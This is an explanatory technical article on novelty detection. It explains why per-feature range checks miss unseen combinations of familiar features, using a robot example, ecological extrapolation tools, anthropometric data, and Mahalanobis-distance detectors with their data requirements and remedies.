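# Why per-feature range checks miss unseen combinations of familiar features

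## What is the difference between a new feature value and a new combination?

Novelty detection, or out-of-distribution detection, is the task of recognising that a system has met a situation unlike those in its training data. It is especially important for an agent that chooses its actions by a reward, a number that scores how well things are going. The agent's designers fitted and tested the reward on training situations. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent still receives a reward and acts on it, although nobody has checked whether the reward is accurate there.

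The simplest tool for the task is the range check, which tests whether each measured quantity separately lies between a lower and an upper bound, usually the smallest and largest values in the training data. It catches a speed higher than any in training, but misses a familiar speed and a familiar passage width that never occurred together.

### A robot that drove fast only in wide passages

This example uses an invented robot that moves through a building, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. A *feature* is one measured quantity that describes the robot's situation. The two features here are speed and clearance, the free space around the robot. A *state* is the full list of feature values at one moment, here a pair of numbers. During training the robot drove fast only in wide passages and went slowly through narrow ones. Both features are on a standardised scale, with mean 0 and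 standard deviation 1, so a speed of +1.5 is one and a half standard deviations above the average. The values of each feature roughly follow a bell curve (a normal distribution). The correlation between the features is 0.9, where 1 would mean that either feature determines the other exactly.

The *marginal distribution* of speed describes how often each speed occurs, regardless of clearance, and clearance has its own marginal distribution. The *joint distribution* describes how often each combination of feature values occurs. The marginal distributions do not determine the joint distribution. A robot that chose its speed without regard to the width of the passage could produce the same two bell curves as the cautious robot. It would have a speed above +1.5 and a clearance below −1.5 about once in every 220 moments, whereas the cautious robot would almost never have this combination. The two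 robots differ in *dependence*, which is the part of the joint distribution that the marginal distributions do not determine.

The *support* of the training distribution is the region of states that it can produce. A bell curve never reaches zero, so for this robot we use the region where training states have a realistic chance of falling, which is a thin ellipse along the diagonal from slow-and-narrow to fast-and-wide.

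A *detector* is a rule that gives each state a novelty score and raises an alarm when the score passes a *threshold*. An alarm on an ordinary state is a *false alarm*. A lower threshold catches more novel states but also causes more false alarms. In a range check, the score is the number of features out of bounds, and one is enough for an alarm. The states that raise no alarm form a *box*, which for two features is a rectangle. *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) defines the box for n features as the set of points (x₁, …, xₙ) in which every xᵢ lies in the interval [aᵢ, bᵢ].

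The fast-and-wide state has speed +1.5 and clearance +1.5, and the fast-and-narrow state has speed +1.5 and clearance −1.5. None of these values is unusual. Speed exceeds +1.5 in about 7% of training moments, and clearance falls below −1.5 equally often. A range check built from a thousand independent training states would typically have bounds near −3.2 and +3.2, so both states would pass easily.

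Subtracting clearance from speed shows that only the fast-and-wide state resembles the training data. In training, this difference averages 0, with a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.9), or about 0.45. The difference is 0 in the fast-and-wide state but 3 in the fast-and-narrow state, which is 6.7 standard deviations above the average. If the differences followed a true bell curve, one this high would occur about once in a hundred billion draws. Real data rarely follow the curve that far from the average, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the fast-and-narrow state is clearly unlike the training data.

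Tighter bounds do not help. The slow-and-narrow state (−1.5, −1.5) is as ordinary as the fast-and-wide one. A box that contains both must accept every speed and every clearance from −1.5 to +1.5, so it also contains the fast-and-narrow state. To exclude that state, an engineer would have to reject all clearances of −1.5 and below or all speeds of +1.5 and above, and either choice would raise false alarms on about 7% of ordinary moments. For any number of features, a box that contains two states also contains every state that takes some values from one and the rest from the other.

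Cheng and colleagues found this problem in monitors for neural networks, where the features are the outputs of neurons in one layer. They call a corner of the box "unsupported" if no training example falls in it. In one of their illustrations, the top-left and bottom-right corners are unsupported, as they would be for the robot's data. The monitor accepts any input that lands in such a corner, although the network's prediction there is an extrapolation. In their experiments, on images ranging from handwritten digits to traffic signs, the networks were overconfident in these regions. It is less clear how often a real image would land there, since Cheng and colleagues had difficulty producing natural-looking images to match the corners.

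### Marginal novelty and joint novelty

A state shows *marginal novelty* if at least one feature takes a value not seen in training. It shows *joint novelty* if its combination of values is far from the training states, even if each value is familiar. A state with a robot speed of +5 would show marginal novelty. The fast-and-narrow state shows only joint novelty.

Ecologists have written clearly about this distinction because it comes up often in their work. They use species distribution models, which relate the places where a plant or animal has been recorded to the climate there. When they apply a model to another continent or a future climate, they need to know where on the new map it is extrapolating.

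Elith, Kearney and Phillips (2010), in *The art of modelling range-shifting species*, introduced what is now a standard tool for this, the multivariate environmental similarity surface (MESS). They developed it using eight climate variables for the cane toad, an invader still spreading across Australia, and built it into MaxEnt, a free and popular modelling program. According to the documentation of GRASS, an open-source mapping program, MESS measures how similar each variable's value at a place is to that variable's reference values, and the lowest similarity becomes the place's score. A negative score means that at least one variable is out of range. When all variables are within range, places with rare values score lower than places with common ones.

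MESS therefore gives more information than a pass-or-fail check, but despite the word "multivariate" in its name, it handles one variable at a time. Applied to the robot, it would give the fast-and-wide and fast-and-narrow states the same score, because a clearance of −1.5 is as far from the middle of a symmetric bell curve as a clearance of +1.5. Elith and colleagues wrote that MESS maps "will not identify changes in correlations between variables" and called tests for such changes critical. They explained that a model's parameters depend on the correlations in its training data, and that a group of variables may together stand in for an unmeasured cause that limits the species. If the correlations change, the group no longer stands in for that cause. In the toad data, the pairwise correlations did not change much overall, though some varied from place to place.

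Zurell, Elith and Schröder (2012), one of whom helped invent MESS, devoted *Predicting to new environments* to new combinations of values inside the sampled ranges, which they wrote "tend to be overlooked". They called the region these combinations occupy the "implied sample space". It is the part of the box outside the sampled region, which a modeller implicitly treats as known by looking only at ranges.

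To show the effect, the researchers invented a species that responds to temperature and woodland cover, and drew 1,000 samples that spanned the full range of each variable but lacked some combinations of the two. They then fitted a generalized additive model, which continued its fitted trend into the unsampled region, and a set of boosted regression trees, which held its prediction constant from the edge of the sampled data and was wrong where woodland cover was high. The usual plots, which vary one variable and keep the others at their averages, did not reveal the error. The researchers also modeled black grouse in Switzerland. The two models gave similar maps for the present climate but substantially different ones for 2100, mainly in places with novel conditions. The grouse maps count out-of-range values and new combinations together, so they can't be used to work out how much of the disagreement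 came from combinations. The invented species isolates that effect, but with only two variables and a response that the researchers chose.

Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014), in *Here be dragons*, then separated the two kinds of novelty in one tool, ExDet (for "extrapolation detection"). According to a manual from OSGeo, a foundation for open-source mapping software, ExDet measures marginal novelty ("Type 1 novelty") by adding up how far each variable lies outside its range, whereas MESS keeps only the worst one. For places whose values are all in range, it measures joint novelty ("Type 2 novelty") with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between the variables.

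Mesgaran and colleagues tried the tool on *Acacia cyclops*, an Australian shrub introduced to many other countries. In the worldwide projection, 10,785 points lay within the range of the reference data on every variable, so a range check would have passed them all. But 6,617 of them (61%) had distorted correlations between variables.

That share applies to one shrub and one set of climate variables, and other studies with the same tool have found far less. *High‐resolution distribution modeling of a threatened short‐range endemic plant* reports that most of the wider landscape resembled the training areas, and that the differences were typically Type 1, mostly on the highest ground, with stable relations between the variables. *Quo Vadis, Orthotrichum pulchellum* studied a moss spreading through Europe and judged the effect of Type 2 novelty negligible. By contrast, *Assessing cetacean surveys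 throughout the Mediterranean Sea* found that extrapolation covered a larger area for sea temperature, primary productivity and eddy energy in combination than for any of the three alone. Some increase was inevitable, since a place that is out of range on one variable is also new for the combination. How much joint novelty a range check misses seems to depend heavily on the case, and it cannot be determined from the ranges alone.

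Many users still check only the ranges. *Estimating Geographical Variation in the Risk of Zoonotic Plasmodium knowlesi Infection*, a study of a malaria parasite that people catch from animals, turns MESS into a map with two categories, extrapolation where some variable is out of range and interpolation everywhere else. The robot's fast-and-narrow state would count as interpolation under that rule. *Integrated approach to model distribution and assess habitat suitability of killifish species*, a study of streams in Oman, classifies every MESS score of zero or above as "analog conditions".

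### Why range checks are popular

Checking each feature's range separately has sound practical advantages, the most obvious being that it takes little memory and computation. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) presents a box monitor for neural networks and gives the figures. A box in d dimensions needs 2d stored numbers. Building it takes one pass through the training data, and checking a new state takes time proportional to d. A system with 100 features thus stores 200 numbers and makes at most 200 comparisons per state. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) considers shapes with slanted sides, such as zonotopes and polyhedra, which can follow a diagonal cloud of data more closely. It settles on boxes after a preliminary study, partly to keep storage, construction and lookup efficient.

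Range checks also need little data. Each bound depends on only one feature, so an engineer can set the speed limits from one log and the clearance limits from another, without recording the two together. The bounds are also easy to read. Anyone who knows the robot can tell whether "speed between 0.1 and 1.8 metres per second" is sensible, which is harder with a table of correlations.

Henzinger and colleagues point out that when a box monitor raises an alarm, the state is certainly outside the set that the box outlines. A box drawn around all the training data never rejects a training example, but it can still raise false alarms on ordinary states missing from that data. If such a state lies just beyond a bound, Henzinger and colleagues suggest enlarging the box. If it lies far outside, they take it as a sign of insufficient training data. Acceptance is much less informative than an alarm,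 because the box doesn't record where inside it the training examples lay. For novel inputs that fall inside the box, they suggest running another detection method in parallel.

A range check also identifies the feature at fault. Elith and colleagues supplied a companion map that shows which variable drives the MESS score in each place, and GRASS's *r.mess*, a module that computes such maps, can also count the variables that are out of range. An operator who learns that the speed is too high knows what to correct. A new combination can't be reported so simply. ExDet identifies the most influential variable as the one whose removal reduces the distance by the largest percentage, but in the fast-and-narrow state speed and clearance tie, because removing either leaves an ordinary value of the other.

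## How much of the region inside the ranges is empty?

Training states almost never reach two corners of the robot's rectangle, fast-and-narrow and slow-and-wide. A box over d features has 2ᵈ corners, and the share of its volume that training states occupy shrinks rapidly as d grows.

### A ball inside a box

Suppose first that the standardised features are independent and each follows a bell curve. All states at the same distance from the average are equally likely, so the natural outline for the training data is a ball. The largest ball that fits in the box touches the middle of every side. If the box runs from −1 to +1 on each feature, a state lies in this ball when the squares of its feature values add up to 1 or less.

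With two features, the ball is a circle of area π in a square of area 4, so it fills π/4, or 0.785, of the square. Every two further features multiply this share by π/(2d), where d is the new number of features. If the two new features put a point at distance s from the centre, the other features must fit in a ball of radius √(1 − s²), which has (1 − s²)^((d−2)/2) times the volume of the original one. This factor counts as zero where s exceeds 1, and its average over the square in which the two new features vary is π/(2d). For ten features the share is therefore (π/4)(π/8)(π/12)(π/16)(π/20), or about 0.0025.

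| Features | Corners of the box | Share filled by the ball | Share filled by the ellipsoid if all correlations are 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.785 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.0025 | 0.00026 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.000000025 | 0.0000000001 |

The part of the box outside the ball lies towards the corners, where several features are extreme at once. A point with at least four features more than halfway from the centre to a bound is outside the ball, because the squares of those features sum to more than 4 × 0.5² = 1, the ball's squared radius. Such points make up 83% of the volume of a ten-feature box.

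Whether "most of the volume is in the corners" depends on what "corner" means. In the blog post *Is most volume in the corners or not?*, Cook (2017) reconciles two of his earlier posts that seem to disagree. In one, he centred a ball on a corner of a cube and showed that the part of the ball inside the cube shrinks rapidly as dimensions are added. In the other, he wrote that most cases are corner cases. The two are compatible because each corner holds very little volume, but there are a great many corners.

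Correlation makes the occupied region smaller still. It turns the ball into an ellipsoid, which touches the same sides of the box because the spread of each feature has not changed. The ellipsoid's share of the box is the ball's share times the square root of the determinant of the correlation matrix, the table of correlations between all pairs of features. The determinant is 1 when there are no correlations and 0 when some feature follows exactly from the others. For the robot, the determinant is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the ellipse fills 0.785 × √0.19 = 0.34 of the rectangle. With ten features and all correlations equal to 0.5, the determinant is 0.5⁹ × 5.5, or about 0.011, and the share is 2.6 × 10⁻⁴. Most of that emptiness comes from the roundness of the ball, which reduces the share by a factor of 400, while correlation reduces it by a further factor of about 10.

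These figures overstate the emptiness somewhat when there are many features, because many ordinary states then fall outside the ellipsoid. With bounds at ±3.2, the robot's ellipse holds 99.4% of ordinary states, but the ten-feature ellipsoid holds only 58%. An ellipsoid large enough to hold 99% would have about 60 times the volume and would extend beyond the box. Even that ellipsoid would fill at most 1.5% of the box, or 15% if the features were independent.

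Ecologists have found a similar concentration in the traits of living things, even though real data are not ellipsoids. *Characterising functional strategies and trait space of freshwater macroinvertebrates*, a study of beetles, flies, crustaceans and other small water animals, compares the volume their traits occupy with the volume expected under three kinds of independence. The real volume was 23% of what independent, evenly spread traits would fill, 35% of what independent bell curves would fill, and 45% of what remained after randomly shuffling the trait values. Shuffling keeps each trait's own distribution and destroys only the dependence between traits, so dependence removed a little over half of the volume here. *Leaf metabolic traits reveal hidden dimensions of plant form and function* makes similar comparisons for plants, measuring volume with the convex hull (the tightest outline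 without dents). *The global spectrum of plant form and function* analyses six plant traits worldwide and finds the occupied space so constrained that two dimensions capture it.

### Counting combinations of yes/no features

The ranges of 20 features form a box with 1,048,576 corners. If each feature has only two possible values (door open or shut, load on or off), the corners are the only possible states. A training set of 10,000 states covers less than 1% of them, even if all 10,000 are different. Each additional feature doubles the number of combinations.

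If the training data for 20 yes/no features includes one state with every feature at "no" and one with every feature at "yes", a range check passes all 1,048,576 combinations, so it can't flag the unseen ones.

Continuous features have the same problem at any fixed level of detail. *Curses, Blessings, and Surprises in High Dimensions*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with points spaced 0.01 apart. A line of length 1 needs 100 points, and the equivalent grid in five dimensions needs 100⁵, or ten billion. Richard Bellman named this growth the curse of dimensionality. No realistic training set covers every cell of such a grid, so nearly every new state, including ordinary ones, is a combination that never occurred in training. A useful detector has to measure how far a combination is from the training states, or check smaller groups such as pairs of values.

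*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* uses the grid to measure how much of the box is empty. It divides each side of the box into as many intervals as there are data points, then counts the cells covered by smaller boxes around clusters of points. In one example, five points form two clusters, with three points at the upper left and two at the lower right. The small boxes cover 4 and 3 of the 25 cells, so 72% of the large box is empty.

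### Many ranges raise many false alarms

Tightening the ranges would remove some of the empty volume but cause more false alarms. If each range keeps 99% of ordinary values and 100 features are independent, 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of ordinary states pass every check, and the other 63% raise false alarms. Setting the bounds at the smallest and largest training values causes fewer false alarms, but with 1,000 training states, about 18% of ordinary states would still raise one.

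To lower the overall false alarm rate to 1%, each of the 100 ranges would have to include 99.99% of ordinary values. If the values follow bell curves, the bounds would have to move from ±2.6 to ±3.9 standard deviations. Each side of the box would then be about one and a half times as long, and the volume would grow by a factor of nearly 10¹⁸.

Correlation reduces the false alarms because extreme values then tend to occur in the same states. In medical testing, for example, a laboratory flags any result outside the range that covers 95% of healthy people. With two independent tests, 9.75% of healthy people would have at least one flag. In *Comparison of Univariate and Multivariate Reference Interval Methods*, Kutsal Mergen and Karahan (2025) simulated two blood measurements used to diagnose anaemia. The share of people flagged fell from about 9.5% at a correlation of 0.3 to 7.8% at 0.8. It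 would be 5% if both tests always flagged the same people.

The best-known demonstration that range restrictions compound is a United States Air Force study, *The "Average Man"?* (Daniels, 1952). Daniels took the body measurements of 4,063 flying personnel and chose ten that matter for clothing design. He counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, with the limits rounded to suit the available data. Between 24% and 42% of the men qualified on any single measurement. Daniels then went through the measurements one at a time, removing the men who did not qualify on each, and nobody was left after the tenth. The last column below, calculated from his counts for the single measurements, shows how many men would have remained if the measurements had been independent.

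| Measurement | Near average on this one | Still in after this step | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stature | 1,055 | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 1,023 | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 1,253 | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 1,105 | 73 | 22 |
| Vertical trunk circumference | 1,093 | 28 | 6.0 |
| Hip circumference | 1,113 | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 1,713 | 6 | 0.7 |
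| Waist circumference | 990 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 1,114 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 1,008 | 0 | 0.01 |

Multiplying the pass rates as if they were independent would be enough to explain why no man passed all ten steps. Body measurements are correlated, so 12 men were left after six steps, where independence predicts fewer than two, but the correlations were too weak for anyone to pass all ten.

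Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design 70 Years*, repeated Daniels's count with slightly wider bands, 0.35 standard deviations on either side of the mean. Three of 6,068 American military personnel fell within the bands on all ten measurements, and none of 2,391 civilians did. They mistakenly write that Daniels first removed the tallest and shortest 5% of the men, but his count starts from all 4,063.

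### When the empty volume matters

Daniels's result also shows that the size of a region doesn't determine how often a system will enter it. For bell-shaped measurements, people are most densely packed around the average, yet the region there held nobody, because a box 0.6 standard deviations wide on ten measurements has a tiny volume. The corners of a large box have an enormous volume but also hold almost nobody, because the density there is so low.

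Volume also depends on the scale of measurement, so a figure such as 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ is meaningful only for a given scale. If an engineer recorded the logarithm of speed instead of speed, the empty share of the box would change, although every state would be as probable as before. If she replaced each value with its rank in the training data, independent features would fill the box evenly, including the corners, and any remaining emptiness would be due to dependence between features.

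The empty volume is harmless, whatever its size, as long as new states come from the training distribution. The cautious robot would be outside its ellipse in 0.6% of moments however large the rest of the rectangle was. The empty part becomes dangerous when something moves the system into it.

A change in deployment can move inputs into the empty region by changing how features depend on each other while each feature keeps its usual spread. Suppose new control software drives the robot without regard to the width of the passage. The range check would raise an alarm about 0.3% of the time, hardly different from before, but the robot would spend about a third of its time in the part of the rectangle outside the ellipse.

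How likely such a change is depends on what produced the correlation. If it follows from physics, as with a vehicle's weight and the load on its wheels, it will hold in any building, and only a faulty sensor will give readings that violate it. If it comes from habit, local circumstances or a design decision, as the robot's does, it can disappear suddenly.

Tests on neural networks give mixed evidence on how often novel inputs land in the empty space inside the ranges. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring* tested monitors on a network for reading handwritten digits, chosen by the resolution-box researchers, with pictures of clothing as the novel inputs. With large boxes, the monitors missed many of the novel inputs. Splitting the boxes into smaller ones removes only empty space, and it greatly reduced the misses, so the empty space was clearly doing harm. False alarms rose noticeably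 only at the finest settings.

Henzinger and colleagues found a case where the empty space mattered less. They compared boxes with "octagons", which add diagonal limits for each pair of neurons and so cut off corners like the robot's. On handwritten digits, boxes on four layers of the network detected more novel inputs than octagons on one layer, with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. An input that falls in an empty corner in one layer may be out of range in another. The comparison changed both the number of layers and the shape, so it doesn't establish that the corners were harmless on any single layer.

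An agent can also reach the empty part by searching for reward, and in that case volume matters directly. A planner that compares possible states by their reward gives no preference to states for being common in training. Suppose it draws 1,000 candidates evenly from the ten-feature box with correlations of 0.5. On average, 0.26 candidates would fall inside the ellipsoid that touches the sides, and at most about 15 would fall inside the larger one that holds 99% of ordinary states. Nearly every candidate would be where nobody has checked the reward, and the planner would select the one with the highest score.

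Few real planners search so evenly. An agent that imitates its training data or makes small changes to familiar plans will mostly stay near the training states. The risk grows as the agent searches more broadly and can set features more independently. The robot sets its own speed and chooses its own route, so it could reach the fast-and-narrow state by accelerating in a narrow passage.

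## How does Mahalanobis distance detect a combination, and how much data does it need?

A detector can account for the diagonal shape of the robot's cloud of training states by measuring distance relative to how much the data vary in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance does this using only the mean of each feature and the *covariance matrix*, a table of the features' variances and the covariances between every pair. For standardised features such as the robot's, the covariance matrix equals the correlation matrix.

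### Rotating and rescaling the data

The squared distance of a state x from the training mean μ is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix, Σ⁻¹ is its inverse, and ᵀ turns the column of differences into a row so that the product is a single number. The same number results from rotating the axes until the features are uncorrelated, dividing each new coordinate by its standard deviation, and taking the ordinary squared distance from the mean.

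For the robot, the rotated axes are the sum and the difference of speed and clearance, each divided by √2 to preserve lengths. The variance is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 along the sum and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 along the difference. Both example states are at an ordinary distance of 2.12 from the mean, which is 4.5 when squared. The fast-and-wide state lies entirely along the sum, so its D² is 4.5/1.9, or 2.4. The fast-and-narrow state lies entirely along the difference, so its D² is 4.5/0.1, or 45.

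With p features, D² = y₁²/λ₁ + … + yₚ²/λₚ, where yᵢ is the state's coordinate on the i-th rotated axis and λᵢ, an *eigenvalue* of the covariance matrix, is the training variance along that axis. Directions in which the training data hardly vary therefore get the most weight. When features have a strong linear dependence on each other, the variance is small in some direction, and a state that breaks the pattern moves along that direction, so the distance detects the new combination.

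If the data are normally distributed, D² is the sum of p squared standard normal values, so it averages p and follows the chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom. For two features, 1% of ordinary states exceed 9.2. With the alarm threshold set at 9.2, the fast-and-wide state passes with a D² of 2.4, and the fast-and-narrow state raises an alarm with a D² of 45. The accepted region is an ellipse along the diagonal, which suits training states that form a single cluster. If they formed two clusters, the mean could lie in the gap between them. D² would then be lowest in that gap, and the check would treat states there as the most ordinary.

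ExDet, the ecologists' extrapolation tool, turns this distance into a score by dividing a place's D² by the largest D² in the reference data. According to OSGeo, scores from 0 to 1 indicate similar conditions and scores above 1 indicate a new combination. Among 1,000 training states of the robot, the largest D² would typically be about 15, so the fast-and-wide state would score about 0.16 and the fast-and-narrow state about 3. This limit doesn't assume that the data follow a bell curve, but it depends entirely on the record with the largest D². If a faulty reading had put a single fast-and-narrow state into the training data, its D² would be the maximum, and the next state like it would score 1 and pass.

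### Leverage and hidden extrapolation

Statisticians know the same quantity from regression, where a model predicts a response from several features. The *leverage* h of a training case measures how strongly the case's own response pulls the fitted value towards itself. For a linear regression with an intercept, fitted to n cases,

h = 1/n + D²/(n − 1),

with the mean and the covariance matrix estimated from those cases. The formula also applies to a new state. There, h times the variance of the noise gives the variance of the model's estimate, so predictions become less certain as D² grows.

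Dalhousie University's lecture slides *Leverage* give an example in which a model predicts the strength of ten wooden beams from their density (as specific gravity) and moisture. Light beams in this data tend to be moist, but beam 4 is light and dry. It is only 0.8 standard deviations below average in density and 1.0 below in moisture, and other beams are more extreme on each. But it has the highest leverage, 0.60, compared with 0.42 for both the densest beam and the moistest one. Its squared Mahalanobis distance (D²) is 4.5.

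According to the slides, such cases are often difficult to find by looking at the features one at a time or in pairs. The slides also include a textbook rule for detecting *hidden extrapolation*, which is prediction outside the region covered by the data, even though each feature is within its own range. If a new state's leverage is above the largest leverage in the training data, the model is extrapolating. The model can also be extrapolating when leverage is low, because the state may lie in a gap between clusters.

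Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt (2022), in *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles*, show what happens without the rule. They work on JMP, a statistics program in which users move one slider per feature and watch the prediction change. By default, each slider stops at the ends of its feature's range, so the permitted settings form a box. They fitted a linear model of disease progression to ten features of diabetes patients and used the program to find the settings with the highest predicted progression. The solution combined high LDL cholesterol with low total cholesterol, which is impossible because the total includes LDL. Its leverage was 8.62, whereas the largest in the training data was 0.18. When they limited the search by leverage, the solution stayed within the observed relation between the cholesterol measurements.

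### Why estimated distances are too large

So far we have assumed that the robot's covariance matrix is known exactly. In practice, an engineer estimates it from n training states. With p features, this means estimating p(p + 1)/2 distinct variances and covariances. For 50 features, that is 1,275 numbers, compared with 100 for a range check.

D² is undefined if p is equal to n or larger. A set of n states can vary in at most n − 1 directions, just as two points always lie on a line and three points on a plane. With p ≥ n, at least one direction has an estimated variance of exactly zero, and the formula divides by it. Software can substitute a generalised inverse, which ignores the zero-variance directions, but Ash and colleagues point out that every training state then gets the same distance. These distances are useless for setting a limit.

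When n is larger than p but not by much, the estimate exists but is unreliable. Suppose 50 features are independent with variance 1, so the true variance is 1 in every direction. The eigenvalues estimated from 100 states would still range from about 0.09 to about 2.9. The small ones come from directions in which those 100 states happened to vary little. A new ordinary state varies by the normal amount in those directions, but D² divides its squared deviation by a variance that is up to eleven times too small.

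With p = 50 features and n = 100 normally distributed training states, the D² of a new ordinary state averages 104, although its true value averages 50. About 83% of new ordinary states would exceed the chi-squared limit of 76. Testing the detector on its training data won't reveal this problem, because the training states average 49.5. Leverage can't exceed 1, so no training state can have a D² above 98, which is less than the average for new states. A limit set at the largest training distance, as in ExDet, would therefore raise false alarms on more than half of new ordinary states.

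The correct limit for a new state, which Ash and colleagues give in their paper, is

p(n + 1)(n − 1) / (n(n − p)) × F,

where F is the 99% point of the F-distribution with p and n − p degrees of freedom. For 50 features and 100 training states, this is about 100 × 1.95, or 195. The table, calculated for 50 normally distributed features, shows how the problem fades with more data.

| Training states | Average D² of a new ordinary state | False alarms with the limit at 76 | Correct 99% limit |
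|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 104 | 83% | 195 |
| 200 | 68 | 27% | 111 |
| 500 | 56 | 5% | 87 |
| 1,000 | 53 | 2.5% | 81 |

With ten training states per feature, the chi-squared limit thus still gives five times as many false alarms as intended. The states must also be independent. A robot that records its speed ten times a second produces many nearly identical states, which add little information about how the features vary together.

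The corrected limit removes the excess false alarms, but the distances are still noisy, so the check is less sensitive. Suppose the robot has 48 more features, all independent and all ordinary when it drives fast into a narrow passage. With the true covariance matrix, D² would average 45 + 48 = 93 and exceed the limit of 76 about 97% of the time. With a matrix estimated from 100 states, it would exceed the corrected limit of 195 a little under half the time.

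### Remedies and their prices

*Shrinkage* replaces the estimated matrix S with a weighted average, (1 − w)S + wT, where T is a simple target matrix and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf use a T with the average variance on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Their formula sets w from the data to minimise the expected squared error of the whole matrix, so w is large when data are scarce and close to zero when they are plentiful. Ash and colleagues use a variant by Schäfer and Strimmer that keeps each feature's own variance in T. Both versions raise the small eigenvalues and make the matrix invertible even when p exceeds n.

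However, shrinkage pulls the correlations towards zero, and new combinations are detected through those correlations. For the robot, a weight of 0.2 would reduce the correlation from 0.9 to 0.72 and the D² of the fast-and-narrow state from 45 to 16. At a weight of 0.5, D² would be 8.2 and the detector would no longer flag the state. At a weight of 1, both example states would get the same score.

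Ash and colleagues measured this effect in simulations that resemble the robot's case. They generated correlated features, took the most strongly correlated pair, and moved a test point step by step from the centre of the data to a corner of the box. False alarms stayed below 5%. With 20 features, the detector missed many mild extrapolations but caught more as the training set grew. With 100 features and far fewer training states than features, it missed most of them. Ash and colleagues consider it desirable to flag fewer points when the sample is small, since its correlations may be due to chance. That makes sense for an analyst exploring a model, but a robot that could hit a wall may need a detector that flags more points, even if that means more false alarms.

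Contaminated training data need a different remedy. Suppose a faulty clearance sensor wrongly recorded one in ten training states as fast and narrow. Those records would stretch the ellipse towards themselves, and the D² of the fast-and-narrow state would drop from 45 to 7.4, below the limit. Leverage has the same weakness. According to the Dalhousie University slides, a case that occurs r times in the data has a leverage of at most 1/r, so identical outliers can mask one another.

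The *minimum covariance determinant* method searches for the subset of training states, usually between half and three quarters of them, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. A smaller determinant means an ellipsoid with less volume, so this subset is the most compact majority. The method computes the mean and the covariance matrix from that subset, then enlarges the matrix to make up for the missing outer states. In the example, it would exclude the faulty records and bring D² back to around 45. However, the search takes much longer than a plain estimate, and the method makes a shortage of data worse because the subset itself must contain more states than there are features. It also can't distinguish errors from rare but legitimate situations. If the robot had driven safely through narrow passages at speed in 10% of its training, the detector would raise an alarm each time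 it did so again.

An engineer can also drop the directions with the smallest variances, where the estimates are worst. A common rule keeps just enough directions to account for 95% of the total variance. In the robot example, the sum of speed and clearance has a variance of 1.9 out of a total of 2, which is 95%, so the rule keeps the sum and discards the difference between them. Because the fast-and-narrow state has an average sum, its D² falls from 45 to 0, the same as for a perfectly average state. Process engineers avoid this by monitoring the discarded directions on a separate chart.

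### Mahalanobis distance on the features of neural networks

A layer of a neural network often supplies hundreds or thousands of features, one per neuron. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) introduced the detector that most later work builds on. The detector computes a mean for each class the network has learned, and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. It scores a new input by its D² from the closest class mean. Before scoring, it moves the input slightly towards that class, and it combines the scores from several layers.

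Using a separate mean for each class handles separate clusters, and sharing one covariance matrix across classes eases the shortage of data. ImageNet has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, or just over 1,000 images per class on average, and a typical network has 1,024 features in its last layer. That is barely enough to estimate a matrix for each class, so the shared matrix is estimated from all the images. Sharing the matrix means assuming that every class varies in the same way.

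Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that assumption implausible and investigated why the method works. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and used pictures of house numbers as the novel inputs. They measured detection with the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random novel input above a random ordinary one, given here as a percentage, where guessing gives 50. The distance scored 93.9 using all 512 directions, 88.1 using only the nine with the largest variances, and 94.1 using only the other 503. When the network classified objects, however, the top nine directions gave 94.1% accuracy and the rest gave 20.5%. The directions that contributed little to classification were therefore more useful for detecting novel inputs than the top nine, and dropping them would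 have made the detector worse.

Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, found the opposite. They applied large image models trained on general data, without retraining, to new collections, including one of breast cancer microscope images. A specialised collection leaves many of a general model's features unused, so some variances are close to zero and the distance magnifies noise. Bolluyt and Comaniciu therefore kept only the largest-variance directions, enough to cover 95% or 99% of the variance, depending on how quickly the variances fell off. In 22 of 24 comparisons, this detected novel images better than both the full Mahalanobis distance and the ordinary distance. But their rule would discard the robot's difference direction. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found both patterns when they removed directions step by step.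 Some networks needed only a few large-variance directions, while one did best with mainly small-variance ones, so a direction's variance alone doesn't show whether it holds noise or a real constraint.

Outliers in the training data also cause problems. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, argue that outliers inflate the variance in some directions and so hide novel inputs that lie in those directions. Their method adjusts the covariance matrix for each new input, reducing the variance in the direction of that input's features, but only within the low-variance directions, to leave the main structure of the data intact. They report better results than earlier methods in most of their tests, which covered two networks for CIFAR images and five for ImageNet.

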